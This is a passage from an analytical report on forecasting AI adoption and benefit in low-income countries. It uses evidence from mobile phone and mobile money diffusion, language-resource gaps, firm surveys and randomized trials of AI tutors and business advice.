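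However, the median teacher used the chatbot on only about one day a month and sent about three questions, while the busiest tenth sent 21 or more. The researchers left out anyone who never sent a question after the training day. This excluded 60 of the 529 teachers with a known training date. Including them lowers the share who used the chatbot at least once a month on average from 53% to about 47%.

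The quarter of trained teachers still active in the seventeenth month is not necessarily a sign of failure, since it is close to the 25.7% of mobile money accounts that people use in a given month. The comparison is rough, because many of those accounts are old or duplicates. The ratio of active to registered users is a useful early test of an AI pilot. In the data that Evans and Pirchio collected, it was about half in Kenya, 9% in South Africa and 6% in Nigeria. Haiti's first two mobile money services signed up 840,000 subscribers in a year, but the country later had only 60,000 active users. If an AI project reports only sign-ups, readers can't tell whether many of those people use it, as in Kenya, or few do, as in Haiti.

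Much of the service's usefulness to teachers seems to have depended on training. Björkegren and Blumenstock (2023), in *Technology for Development*, recall that in the early pilot many teachers could not phrase a question that got a useful answer. Those who kept going learned by trial and error and by seeing how colleagues used the service. The training in Sierra Leone lasted between one hour and several. A forecaster should therefore lower an estimate based on the results there if the new service comes without training.

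Other evidence is thinner. *Teacher Professional Development on WhatsApp and LLMs* (2026) found that 47 primary school teachers in Cameroon rated a WhatsApp chatbot for professional training as more usable than an online form, though no easier to learn. Ratings from a short trial can show that people like the channel, but not whether they would still be using it a year later. The eye-disease tool that rejected so many nurses' photographs failed even though it met a real need and had staff to run it. We know about that failure because researchers studied it closely. Most stalled pilots are never written up, so published results will make AI services look more useful than they are on average.

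There is some evidence of demand outside pilots. Björkegren and colleagues cite an estimate that low-income and lower-middle-income countries produce about 15% of the world's web search traffic but 25% of its chatbot traffic. Lower-middle-income countries, which include India, probably account for nearly all of that chatbot traffic.

### Language

A chatbot that works badly in someone's language is less useful to them, whatever it costs. This was barely a problem in Sierra Leone, because 95% of the surveyed teachers said English was a main language at home. Few other groups in low-income countries use English at home so widely, so the study probably overstates how well a similar chatbot would do elsewhere.

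In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025), Misra, Zamir and colleagues at Microsoft tried to measure the effect across countries, using the company's AI User Share as their measure of adoption. They sorted languages into three groups by how much text exists online, then gave each country the group of its dominant language. They put Zambia in the low-resource group. One of their examples of a low-resource language is Chichewa, which many Zambians speak under the name Nyanja.

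In 2025 an average of 9.9% of working-age people used AI in low-resource-language countries and 21.3% elsewhere, a gap of 11.4 points. Most of that gap has little to do with language, because low-resource-language countries are also poorer and less connected. The researchers therefore gave more weight to the other countries that resembled them in income, electricity, internet access and age structure. They then modelled the log-odds of AI use, which keeps the estimates between 0% and 100%.

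After these adjustments the gap was 2.1 points. On that estimate, AI use in low-resource-language countries would have been 12.1% instead of 10.0% without the language problem. The researchers describe this as a shortfall of about 20%, because 2.1 is 21% of 10.0, but it is 17% of 12.1%. Income, infrastructure and age account for the other four fifths of the original gap.

The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.8 points. Three other methods gave gaps between 1.7 and 2.3 points, but two of their confidence intervals just included zero. Few rich, well-connected countries resemble the low-resource group, so after weighting, the comparison rests on the equivalent of about 21 countries. The researchers did not control for schooling or literacy, and either could explain part of the remaining gap.

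The country labels are another source of error. Kenya, Nigeria, Mali and South Sudan count as high-resource because of English or French, though many of their people speak neither well. Sierra Leone and Ghana count as low-resource, but they are assigned the same regional figure for AI use as Nigeria and Mali. Comparing these four countries therefore can't show a difference between the groups, even if one exists. Errors like these usually make an effect look smaller than it is, and the researchers report that other ways of classifying countries gave similar or larger gaps.

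The study therefore suggests only that countries where most people speak a low-resource language use AI somewhat less than similar countries do. It can't show whether the speakers of those languages are the people who don't use AI, or how many would start if models improved. Björkegren, writing for the Center for Global Development, suggests a more direct test. AI companies could publish the share of questions asked in each language in each country, compare it with the languages people there speak at home, and report how often users give up in each language.

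Changes over time within a country are better evidence in one respect, because income and electricity barely change in a few months. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) partly attributes the recent acceleration in Asia to models getting better at Asian languages, with the biggest gains in South Korea, Thailand and Japan. But other things changed at the same time, as they did in South Korea, and Korean, Thai and Japanese all have far more text online than Chichewa.

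Zambia's 13.1% usage in early 2026 already reflects how well models worked in local languages, so forecasters should not subtract a language penalty from the fitted curve. They can use the estimate to predict what would happen if models became as good in Nyanja and Bemba as in widely written languages. A 21% rise would take usage to 15.9%. At its present speed of 0.15 a year in log-odds, Zambia would otherwise take about a year and a half to get there. Across the confidence interval, the time gained ranges from four months to two and a half years.

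The 21% effect is probably too low for the 2030s. Many of the Zambians now online read English, the official language, but those who come online later are less likely to, so a model that works only in English would lose more of them. Language would then lower the ceiling on adoption more than it lowers use now. A forecast for 2035 should assume an effect larger than 21%, up or down depending on whether AI works by voice in local languages by then.

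## Estimating who is reached late within a country

Microsoft estimates that 13.1% of working-age Zambians used AI in early 2026. That figure averages office workers in Lusaka with farmers far from any town, and a ministry that wants to reach the farmers needs a separate figure for them. Published estimates seldom break down AI use in poor countries by sex, income, schooling or location, so forecasters have to estimate the gaps between groups from past gaps in mobile phone use.

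### Who got phones first in Kenya

Aker and Mbiti tabulated two national surveys of Kenya, which covered 4,418 people in 2006 and 6,598 in 2009. The surveys show how far ahead of everyone else the country's first phone owners were. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Aker and Mbiti's figures.

| Groups compared | Owned a phone, 2006 | Owned a phone, 2009 | Ratio, 2006 and 2009 | Odds ratio, 2006 and 2009 |
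|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 32.4% and 23.0% | 53.9% and 41.6% | 1.4 and 1.3 | 1.6 and 1.6 |
| Under 55 and over 55 | 29.3% and 14.5% | 50.9% and 27.7% | 2.0 and 1.8 | 2.4 and 2.7 |
| Town and country | 49.2% and 16.8% | 73.7% and 35.9% | 2.9 and 2.1 | 4.8 and 5.0 |
| Finished primary school and did not | 41.1% and 8.9% | 65.0% and 22.8% | 4.6 and 2.9 | 7.1 and 6.3 |
| Better-off 60% and poorest 40% | 42.0% and 7.0% | 64.6% and 21.6% | 6.0 and 3.0 | 9.6 and 6.6 |

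Every gap in ownership narrowed as a ratio but widened in percentage points. The gap between urban and rural areas, for example, grew from 32 to 38 points. A gap measured either way at one date is not a safe estimate of the gap at another, because both measures change as ownership grows.

The odds ratio, which divides one group's odds of ownership by another's, changed much less. In 2009 the odds were 1.17 for men (0.539/0.461) and 0.71 for women (0.416/0.584), which gives a ratio of 1.6, the same as in 2006. One would expect a steady odds ratio if ownership in both groups followed the same logistic curve a few years apart. Two surveys in one country aren't enough to show that this holds generally, and the gap by wealth did shrink, probably because handsets became cheaper.

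The logarithm of the odds ratio, divided by the yearly gain in log-odds, is the number of years one group trails the other. At Kenya's yearly gain of 0.29 for handsets, women in 2009 were less than two years behind men. Rural people were about five and a half years behind urban people, and the poorest 40% were about six and a half years behind everyone else.

A service that runs on phones could add a further gap to the one in phone ownership. M-Pesa added little to the gap by wealth. In 2009 it had 87 users for every 100 phone owners among the poorest 40% of Kenyans, and 81 among the rest. It did add a gap by schooling, with 72 users per 100 phone owners among people who had not finished primary school and 85 among those who had. These ratios are rough, because some M-Pesa users had no phone of their own. M-Pesa customers have to read a short menu. Using a text chatbot takes much more reading,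 so the schooling gap is likely to be wider for chatbots.

In *Mobile Divides*, Blumenstock and Eagle (2010) found a similar mix of early owners in Rwanda by combining an operator's call records with a phone survey of its subscribers, then comparing the subscribers with the whole population. Phone owners were considerably wealthier, better educated and more often male than the population as a whole. Women were more likely than men to use a shared phone. The call records showed only modest differences between men and women, but richer subscribers used their phones far more than poorer ones. Forecasters should therefore expect the income gap to be wider in how much people use AI than in who uses it.

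### Women and mobile internet

The GSMA defines the gender gap as how much less likely women are than men to own or use something. Its *Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026* puts the gap across low- and middle-income countries at 7% for phone ownership, 13% for smartphones and 12% for mobile internet. The report is based on more than 16,000 interviews in 14 countries and on modelling for the others. The odds ratios in the table are calculated from its regional figures for adults.

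| Mobile internet | Women using it, 2017 | Gender gap, 2017 | Women using it, 2025 | Gender gap, 2025 | Odds ratio, 2017 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 23% | 36% | 35% | 26% | 1.9 and 1.7 |
| South Asia | 17% | 66% | 51% | 25% | 4.9 and 2.0 |
| All low- and middle-income countries | 42% | 25% | 65% | 12% | 1.8 and 1.5 |

In sub-Saharan Africa, the odds ratio between men and women for mobile internet is now close to the one for Kenyan handsets in the 2000s. The ratio has fallen fast in South Asia, so a forecast there should not assume a constant gap. A narrowing gap also does not necessarily mean fewer women offline. In sub-Saharan Africa, the number of women offline rose from 211 million to 226 million between 2017 and 2025, because the adult population grew faster than internet use spread.

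According to GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026), the gender gap in mobile internet use tends to be two to three times wider in the countryside than in towns, a difference that regional averages hide. Men and women are about equally aware of mobile internet and face the same main obstacles, but women have less income and schooling to overcome them.

The percentage gap between two groups depends on which group is the baseline, so it helps to check which one a source uses. In Afrobarometer surveys of 39 African countries, 50.8% of men and 42.4% of women had a phone that could go online. Men were therefore 20% more likely than women to have one, and women were 17% less likely than men.

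### What happened when researchers gave women phones

Free phones alone may not close the gap in ownership between women and men, because many women may not keep them. A trial in Tanzania studied 2,000 women who had no phone, giving a basic phone to some and a smartphone to others, chosen at random. Another group received cash worth as much as a basic phone. Roessler et al. (2021), in *The economic impact of mobile phone ownership*, report that after thirteen months, yearly consumption per person was 20% higher in the households of women offered a smartphone than in the control group. The gains came through women's own control and use of the phones. Only 34% of the women given smartphones still had them at the end, which lowered the average gain.

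*Smartphone Ownership, Economic Empowerment and Women's Property Rights* (Roessler, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) reports a later trial in Blantyre, Malawi, with 1,500 married women who had no phone. The researchers gave 400 women an entry-level smartphone and a training session, another 400 the same with their husbands present, and 400 more about $70 in cash, the price of the phone. The remaining 300 received nothing. Nine months later, 62% of the women trained alone had a phone with them at the interview, compared with 58% of those trained with their husbands, 18% of the cash group and 11% of the control group.

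Most women who had enough money for a smartphone did not buy one and spent the money on food and small trading businesses instead. Cheaper handsets alone would therefore probably bring the poorest women online slowly, because they have more urgent needs.

Almost three quarters of the Malawian women no longer had their phones after 32 months, according to *Closing the Mobile Gender Gap*, an account of the trial by BIGD, a research institute in Bangladesh. Most had not sold them; batteries failed, water got in, or the phones broke. The women given smartphones still scored 0.46 standard deviations above the control group on an index of digital skills, a large difference, and those trained without their husbands gained most. In the cash group, husbands gained more digital skills than their wives, so the gap within those households widened.

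The logistic curve assumes that everyone who adopts a technology remains a user. This is a fair approximation for a whole country, where most owners replace a broken phone, but a poor one for women in poor households. A forecast for these women needs a yearly rate of loss as well as a rate of adoption, and a programme that hands out phones should count how many still work a year later.

### Who uses AI so far

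Direct evidence on who uses AI in poor countries comes mostly from company logs. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, studied 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. They sampled up to 250 users in each of 227 countries and territories, and kept only people with at least five conversations, to exclude one-time users. They used a language model to sort each conversation by purpose: schooling, paid work, household tasks, personal care or leisure.

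Schoolwork was the most common purpose in most countries, and its share tended to be larger in poorer ones. The rank correlation between national income and the share of users who mainly asked about schoolwork was −0.64, where −1 would mean that the poorer of any two countries always had the larger share. For leisure the correlation was +0.69, so its share tended to be larger in richer countries. Earlier research on the internet had found instead that disadvantaged users leaned towards entertainment.

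Daepp and Slaughter offer three explanations. Students may be the first to adopt AI everywhere, and low-income countries are at an earlier stage. People doing paid work may have moved to other chatbots, which they can afford more easily in rich countries. Or needs may differ between rich and low-income countries. The first explanation matters most here. If it holds, early users in low-income countries are largely secondary school or university students, and a curve fitted to them describes the spread of AI among students.

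In Africa and Asia, the share of AI users who mostly wrote in English tended to exceed the estimated share of people who know it. African languages were almost absent. On a test of knowledge and reasoning in many languages, 15 models averaged 41% in five African languages and 65% in twelve languages of Europe and the Americas. Languages in which models scored below about 65% typically had less than a hundredth as many users as English. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so these gaps should be smaller now, but people who started early are still overrepresented among users.

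Björkegren, writing for the Center for Global Development, argues that early users in poor countries are mostly wealthy people whose lives resemble those of people in rich countries. This would explain why, surprisingly, users in countries with less schooling on average send requests that AI completes more successfully, and why Claude users in countries with low adoption are more likely to be programming. It is therefore hard to tell from national averages whether AI is reaching the poor.

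He asks AI companies to publish figures that would help to identify poorer users, besides the breakdown by language:

- the share of users with cheap and with expensive handsets, and how much each group uses AI
- the share of use that comes through phone apps, voice calls and text messages, including services that other organisations build on a company's model
- the split between rural and urban users in each country
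- what people with cheap phones, in remote areas or writing in local languages use AI for

Björkegren expects the figures to show that much of the AI use in low-income countries comes from computers and pricier phones, and that some countries have almost no rural use. He also expects poorer users to ask for more help with homework and less with writing, and to do almost no programming. Companies could test these predictions with records they already hold. Handset price is an imperfect sign of income, because a second-hand phone may have been expensive when new. The records would also leave out poor people who don't use AI, so a forecaster would still need a census or a household survey to work out what share of the poor use it.

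### Firms

Businesses took up mobile phones long before most people did. In 2003, between 83% and 93% of the firms surveyed in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda had them, while in 2006 only 27% of Kenyans owned one. Firms had a pressing need for mobile phones because a Kenyan firm's landline was out of service for an average of 36 days a year.

For AI, the World Bank surveyed firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand in 2026, and in the United States for comparison. The samples ranged from 358 firms in Jordan to 1,355 in India. All were registered businesses in manufacturing, construction or services with at least five employees. The table gives the share that had recently used each kind of AI, with the six developing countries weighted equally. (Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.)

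| | Chatbots | Agents or automated processes |
|---|---|---|
| Six developing countries, 5 to 19 workers | 17% | 8% |
| Six developing countries, 20 or more workers | 27% | 14% |
| United States, 5 to 19 workers | 24% | 14% |
| United States, 20 or more workers | 51% | 42% |

The gap in chatbot use between the developing countries and the United States is 7 points among small firms and 24 points among larger ones. The gaps are wider on an index of depth of use built by World Bank staff, which covers agents, advanced tasks such as coding, use in several parts of the business and customised tools. With larger American firms set at 100, small firms in the developing countries were 13 points behind their American counterparts, and larger ones were 48 points behind.

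A shop with eight workers can probably open a free chatbot on a phone as easily in Lagos as in Ohio. In Nigeria, 21% of firms that kept their main records by hand were using some form of AI. But customising a tool or automating a process takes staff, digital records and managers who can reorganise the work. Among surveyed firms, those that ranked above the median for structured management were 17% more likely to use AI, though they may also differ in other ways.

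These figures don't represent businesses in low-income countries, because none of the six countries surveyed is low-income. In low- and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90% of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves, so the survey left out most of them. The results also depend on which firms are sampled. In another sample of firms in emerging markets, reported in the World Bank's *How AI travels*, about 40% used AI, and nearly a quarter of all firms used it both internally and in what they offer customers. A forecaster should apply the gap between larger and smaller firms only within the range of sizes surveyed, and treat market traders and family farms as individuals.

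### Splitting a national figure

Suppose a forecaster wants to divide Zambia's 13.1% between town and country. Three numbers are enough: the national figure A, the share s of people in the group that adopts early, and an odds ratio R from the phone record. The odds of use in the late group, o, are then the solution of

s × R·o / (1 + R·o) + (1 − s) × o / (1 + o) = A

The left side is the average of the two groups' adoption, weighted by their size. A spreadsheet can find o by trying values. If 45% of working-age Zambians live in towns and R is 4.8, the value for Kenyan phones in 2006, then o is about 0.06, which makes adoption 22% in towns and 6% in rural areas. The group sizes should come from a census, because a survey's sample may not match the population. For example, 59% of the Kenyans interviewed in 2009 were women.

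The table does the same for sex and wealth, with half of the population female, and repeats the split for the forecast of 31% in mid-2035. All the odds ratios come from Kenya in 2006, when phone ownership there was closest to Zambia's present level of AI use.

| Groups | Odds ratio | Early 2026 (national 13.1%) | Mid-2035 (national 31%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 1.6 | 16% and 10% | 36% and 26% |
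| Town and country | 4.8 | 22% and 6% | 49% and 17% |
| Better-off 60% and poorest 40% | 9.6 | 20% and 3% | 46% and 8% |

On this split, the poorest 40% account for about one percentage point of the 13.1% national figure. If all of them stopped using AI, that figure would fall to about 12%, a drop within the error of Microsoft's method. This illustrates Björkegren's point. With the smaller 2009 wealth gap (an odds ratio of 6.6), AI use in the poorest group would reach 11% in 2035 instead of 8%.

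The delays look longer than they were for phones, because AI is spreading more slowly in Zambia (0.15 a year in log-odds) than handsets did in Kenya (0.29). Women would trail men by about three years, rural people would trail townspeople by ten or eleven, and the poorest 40% would trail the rest by thirteen to fifteen.

Multiplying plain ratios is simpler and works tolerably at low adoption, but it fails at high adoption. In 2006, better-off Kenyans were six times as likely as poor ones to own a phone. Applying that ratio to a national figure of 70% would put adoption among the better-off at 105%.

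### When the phone ratios do not carry over

The phone ratio for schooling is the least safe one to apply to AI. People could make calls without reading, so the schooling gap for phones, six or seven to one in odds, is best treated as a minimum for text chatbots. A service that answers spoken questions in local languages could narrow the gap towards the phone figure. The age gap may also be wider than it was for phones if students are the main early users.

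The ratio for wealth depends on handset prices. It fell in Kenya as phones became cheaper, but the memory shortage is now raising prices, so a forecaster should not assume a similar fall in the ratio before about 2028.

For services that run over ordinary calls or text messages, the relevant gap is today's gap in access to any phone, including borrowed ones. That gap is much smaller than the one among Kenya's early phone owners. In sub-Saharan Africa, women are now 10% less likely than men to own a phone and 26% less likely to use mobile internet.

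The ratios also fail when an institution chooses the users. The teachers in Sierra Leone got their chatbot through a school network, and a ministry that puts an AI tool in every clinic determines how many of its users are rural. The gap is then in how often people use the tool, which phone ownership data don't measure.

A forecaster also cannot multiply the ratios to get a figure for, say, poor rural women. Poor people are more likely to live in rural areas and to have left school early, so the separate gaps partly overlap. Multiplying the three ratios in the table gives an odds ratio of 74, which is surely too high. The way the characteristics combine also varies. *Analyzing the Mobile "Digital Divide"* reports that in rural Bangladesh, households where only the husband could read were more likely to own a phone than those where only the wife could.

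The best remedy is to measure the groups directly. A survey of 2,000 adults would include about 800 from the poorest 40%. If 3% of them used AI, there would be about 24 users in that group, and the estimated range for the true share would be roughly 2% to 4%. The range would be a little wider if interviewers visited whole villages at a time. That would be precise enough to show whether the borrowed ratio was badly wrong.

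## Separating use from benefit

By about 2016, somebody in 96% of Kenyan households used mobile money. The best-known study of its effects estimates that it lifted 2% of households out of extreme poverty, or about one for every 48 that used it. Many others gained something without crossing the poverty line, but M-Pesa, Kenya's main mobile money service, was unusually successful. An adoption forecast predicts figures like the 96%, while predicting figures like the 2% requires evidence of how the technology changed users' lives. For phones, most of that evidence comes from a few studies of prices and household spending. For AI in poor countries, there are only a few trials so far.

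### Phones and the price of fish

Until the late 1990s, sardine fishermen in northern Kerala, south India, could not learn prices while at sea. Most beach markets opened only from five to eight in the morning, and a boat could reach just one before the fish spoiled. One Tuesday in January 1997, eleven boats at Badagara found no buyers and dumped their catch, while 27 buyers at two markets within fifteen kilometres were about to leave without any fish. An average boat could have earned as much as 3,400 rupees ($94) after fuel by landing at one of those markets instead.

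For *The Digital Provide*, Jensen (2007) surveyed 300 fishing crews at 15 markets every week from 1996 to 2001. Phone companies switched on their networks in one region of the coast at a time, in January 1997, July 1998 and May 2000, so Jensen could compare price changes where phones had just arrived with changes elsewhere over the same months. The table gives the average gap between the highest and lowest sardine price in each region, in rupees per kilogram.

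| | No phones anywhere | Phones in region 1 | Phones in regions 1 and 2 | Phones in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | 7.60 | 1.86 | 1.32 | 1.22 |
| Region 2 | 8.19 | 7.30 | 1.79 | 1.57 |
| Region 3 | 8.24 | 7.27 | 7.60 | 2.56 |

When region 1 got phones, its price gap fell by 5.74 rupees, while the gap in region 2, which still had no phones, fell by 0.89, so phones account for about 4.85 rupees of the drop. The same thing happened twice more as the network spread. At least 60% of boats in each region acquired phones, and 30 to 40% of fishermen began selling outside their home market on a given day. Before phones, 5 to 8% of crews could not sell their catch on an average day, but afterwards all of them could.

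After mobile phones arrived, fishermen's profits rose by 8% and the price of sardines fell by 4%. The lower price saved consumers only a tiny share of their total spending. Crews without phones also gained, because on days of heavy catches the boats with phones sold their fish elsewhere, leaving less competition for local buyers. Counting only phone owners would therefore miss some of the people who benefited.

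For *On the Importance of Price Information to Fishers and to Economists*, Srinivasan and Burrell (2015) spent three months in Kerala in 2012 and conducted 80 interviews. They accept Jensen's price results but argue that phones worked so well because of earlier changes in who lent money to fishermen. Moneylenders used to finance boats and take the catch at whatever price they chose. From the 1980s, cooperatives offered loans and hired auctioneers to sell on the fishermen's behalf, which left many crews free to choose a market.

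Even in 2012, price information mattered mostly to the largest crews. A boat with 45 to 50 people borrowed from investors at several landing sites so that it had an auctioneer wherever it landed. Smaller boats, with four or five people, usually had one investor and sold at their home landing site. The owner of one such boat had sold elsewhere only five or six times in the past year. Jensen's fishermen had reported no credit ties that forced them to sell to a particular buyer, but Srinivasan and Burrell found some such ties.

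Steyn (2016), in *A Critique of the Claims About Mobile Phones and Kerala Fisherman*, goes further and doubts the result itself. Steyn objects that Jensen compared prices between 7:30 and 8:00, although Steyn saw some markets selling fish at eleven or later in 2014. This objection is weak because most markets closed at eight in the years Jensen studied, and the results held at other times of the morning. It also doesn't explain why prices converged three times, each time soon after a region got phones. Steyn's other main objection, that Jensen generalised from one stretch of coast to the whole developing world, is much stronger.

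Aker (2010), in *Information from markets near and far*, estimated that the arrival of phones in Niger between 2001 and 2006 reduced differences in grain prices between markets by 10 to 16%, whereas a similar measure fell by about 80% in Kerala. Grain keeps for months, and traders in Niger already travelled between weekly markets to compare prices, so there were probably smaller price differences for phones to remove. In Niger, phones reduced the differences more between markets with higher transport costs. They mainly helped traders, because few rural people had a signal at first.

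### M-Pesa and poverty

The estimate for M-Pesa comes from Suri and Jack (2016), *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*. Suri and Jack compared households by how many M-Pesa agents opened within one kilometre of them between 2008 and 2010, then looked at how the households were living in 2014. They did this rather than compare users with non-users because people who sign up for a new service may differ from those who don't.

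Households that gained more mobile money agents nearby tended to spend more and be less poor, especially if they were headed by women. A woman-headed household that went from no agents to six spent about 18.5% more per person than one that gained none, and was 9.2 percentage points less likely to be in extreme poverty (under $1.25 a day). In the sample, 43.3% of people were that poor. When Suri and Jack measured growth in spending since 2008 instead of its level in 2014, they found gains only for households headed by women. They think mobile money made it easier to save and to get through bad times, and that this helped women move from farming into trade.

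To get national figures, they multiplied the effect of one extra agent by the average increase in agents and by the number of households in the country. They estimated that 194,000 households had left extreme poverty and 185,000 women had switched to business or retail as their main work. If the household figure scales with their overall estimate for poverty, its range is roughly 90,000 to 300,000 from sampling error alone.

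In *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?*, Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere (2019) reject the finding and make six objections. One objection, that much of M-Pesa's profit goes to foreign shareholders, is more about dependence than poverty. The other five vary in strength.

- **There was no control group, and agents choose richer places.** Households that gained few agents did serve as a comparison. Suri and Jack also checked that the early spread of agents was unrelated to how well off households already were, and ignored agents who arrived after 2010 because companies may have placed them more strategically.
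- **Many small businesses fail.** Almost 46% of small Kenyan businesses close within a year. But the 2014 survey came several years after the agents arrived, so its averages include women whose businesses had already failed.
- **New traders take customers from old ones.** This is a serious objection. If the traders who lost sales lived near the same new agents, the survey averages include their losses. If they lived further away, their losses make the comparison households poorer and M-Pesa's effect look larger than it was.
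- **Mobile money led people into debt.** By 2019 Kenyans had more than 15 million accounts with M-Shwari, a savings and loan service that runs on M-Pesa, and some borrowed to gamble. Savings rose where agents opened, but a survey that ended in 2014 could not capture debts people took on later.
- **Fast transfers help only people with richer relatives.** That affects who gains more than whether anybody does.

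The loss of households from the survey is at least as worrying. Suri and Jack began with 3,000 households and had data on 1,608 by 2014, partly because they dropped Nairobi. If families who did badly were more likely to move away from places with many agents, the estimate is too high. Mobile money probably did reduce poverty in Kenya, but the estimate of 194,000 households is too uncertain to apply to another country or technology.

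### Trials of AI

The clearest evidence against treating AI use as a benefit comes from Kenya. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 small business owners through Facebook advertisements. They gave a random group a WhatsApp assistant that answered each question with three to five pieces of advice, using GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The others received a printed-style business guide, which owners almost never use. The researchers surveyed everyone four times over two months, and 97% completed all four surveys.

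On average, the assistant made no detectable difference to revenue and profit. The estimated effect was 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how much businesses typically differ from one another), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. But owners whose businesses were performing above the median before the trial gained about 15%, while the rest lost about 8%. A later version of *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* puts the loss at nearly 10% and reports the gain with less certainty.

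Weaker and stronger businesses asked similar questions, got similar advice and were about equally likely to act on it, but they chose different advice to follow. Weaker businesses tended to follow generic suggestions to cut prices and advertise, which lowers revenue and raises costs if the suggestions don't suit the business. Stronger ones picked out specific ideas, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash. Both groups would have counted as users in an adoption survey.

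The trial covered only two months, and the median participant was a 26-year-old with a college degree, so it provides little evidence about market traders who have never been online. Newer models may also give less generic advice, but the owner would still have to decide which suggestions to follow.

Results in schools are better. Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024) tested Rori, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp, with about 1,000 pupils in 11 schools in Ghana. Pupils who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months improved by 0.37 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move an average pupil to about the 64th percentile. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) ran a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria in which secondary school students practised English with Microsoft's Copilot under a teacher's guidance. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard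 deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 59th percentile, and stronger students gained more. According to the World Bank, AI tutoring has improved learning in several other countries.

Both trials gave pupils extra study time as well as AI, so some of the gain may have come from the extra time. Schools also scheduled and supervised the sessions. A pupil who downloads a chatbot to do their homework uses AI just as much, but there is no reason to expect the same gain. A forecaster should apply the trial results only to pupils in similar programmes. A service's popularity with teachers also does not show that their pupils learn more. The Sierra Leone chatbot study measured how much teachers used the chatbot and how accurate it was, but not whether pupils learned more.

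Health care has the least evidence. By the World Bank's count, only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. Most studies test accuracy, which matters but comes well before any benefit to patients. Tools also often do worse in poor countries than where companies developed them. Under Development, a blog about lower-income countries, reports that one model for detecting tuberculosis flagged only about a quarter of the abnormal X-rays in a South African screening study. It also reports that a skin-disease app with a reported accuracy of about 70% included the right diagnosis among its top five guesses only 17% of the time on dark skin in Uganda.

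### Will AI be the next leapfrog?

*Under Development* argues that AI will not do for poor countries what mobile phones did, because people there lack the things AI needs to be useful, few of them do the office work it improves most, and their biggest problems lie elsewhere. It also argues that most of the gains would go to the better-off and to the owners of the models.

The World Bank (2026) is far more hopeful. In announcing its *World Development Report 2026*, it said that AI could let developing countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century. Doctors, teachers and farm advisers are scarce in these countries, so a tool that does part of their work should be worth more there. But the World Bank says this depends on governments improving electricity, internet access, skills and institutions, which are much the same things that Under Development says are missing. They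 disagree mainly about how likely those improvements are and how much AI can do in the meantime.

Useful technologies seem to attract investment in the complements they need when those are cheap, but often not when they are expensive. Optimists argue that a useful enough technology attracts the investment it needs, and phones partly support this, since operators and shopkeepers found ways round the lack of grid power. But electricity has been useful for 140 years, and about 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa still lack it.

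Good management is also a complement, and is harder to supply. In an experiment in Indian textile factories, free consulting raised productivity by 17%, but most firms did not adopt the same practices on their own, though the information was freely available. The Kenyan trial fits this pattern. A teacher who already uses WhatsApp needs much less to benefit from a text chatbot, so this argument applies more to firms than to individuals with questions.

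Low-income countries have few office jobs. About 57% of their workers are in agriculture, compared with 3% in high-income countries. The World Bank estimates that AI could make 16.2% of jobs in developing countries meaningfully more productive, close to the 18.7% in high-income countries. It estimates that only 4.5% of jobs in developing countries are at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. The productivity estimate for developing countries is high partly because it includes middle-income countries such as India and Brazil, where far more people work in offices than in Zambia or Malawi.

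The 16.2% also measures potential. Workers have to use AI to gain from it, and AI use in the Global South is about 56% of the level in the North. If everyone who could benefit gained equally from using it, the gain per job in developing countries would be about half of that in rich ones (0.87 × 0.56), though the country groups don't match exactly. In its own report, the World Bank expects a much smaller effect on productivity in developing economies if adoption and the mix of jobs stay as they are.

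Estimates like these add up the tasks AI can do in a job. Wasif (2025) reports in *AI and the Global Majority* that Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks these estimates leave out the work that falls between tasks. The number of radiologists, for example, has grown since a famous prediction that AI would replace them.

The strongest argument against leapfrogging is that many problems have causes that better information would not fix. A review of trials found that farm advice often taught farmers new methods, and sometimes persuaded them to use them, but did not reliably raise harvests or profits. Many farmers had no credit to buy seed and fertiliser, or no buyers for a larger crop. Five-year survival from breast cancer is about 90% in the United States and 40% in South Africa, and finding tumours earlier would do little to close that gap where drugs and radiotherapy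 machines are scarce.

But sometimes people lack information or expertise, and then supplying it works. Fishermen in Kerala needed to know prices and could act on them. Pupils in Ghana needed more practice with feedback. The World Bank points out that shortages of radiologists are worst in low- and lower-middle-income countries, so an AI tool that reads scans could matter a great deal where patients can get treatment afterwards. Forecasters therefore have to assess whether AI helps one problem at a time, and a general verdict on leapfrogging is of little use to them.

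The evidence on whether gains go to better-off users is mixed. In Kenya, AI advice helped the stronger businesses, while the mobile money service M-Pesa helped households headed by women. This may be because M-Pesa did the same simple job for everybody, while the value of business advice depends on which suggestions the owner follows. Ownership affects how much of the money stays in a country, but people can gain from a service even when its profits go abroad, as M-Pesa's users did.

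### Discounting an adoption forecast

These cases suggest a way to turn a forecast of use into a forecast of benefit. The forecaster names the outcome, such as harvests or exam results, finds what limits it now, and asks whether AI supplies that thing. The adoption forecast then shrinks in three steps:

share who benefit = A × u × c × q

A is the share of the group who use AI, and u is the share of those users who use it for the purpose in question. Of these, c is the share whose main obstacle is the lack of something AI can supply, and q is the share of this last group who get good answers and act on them.

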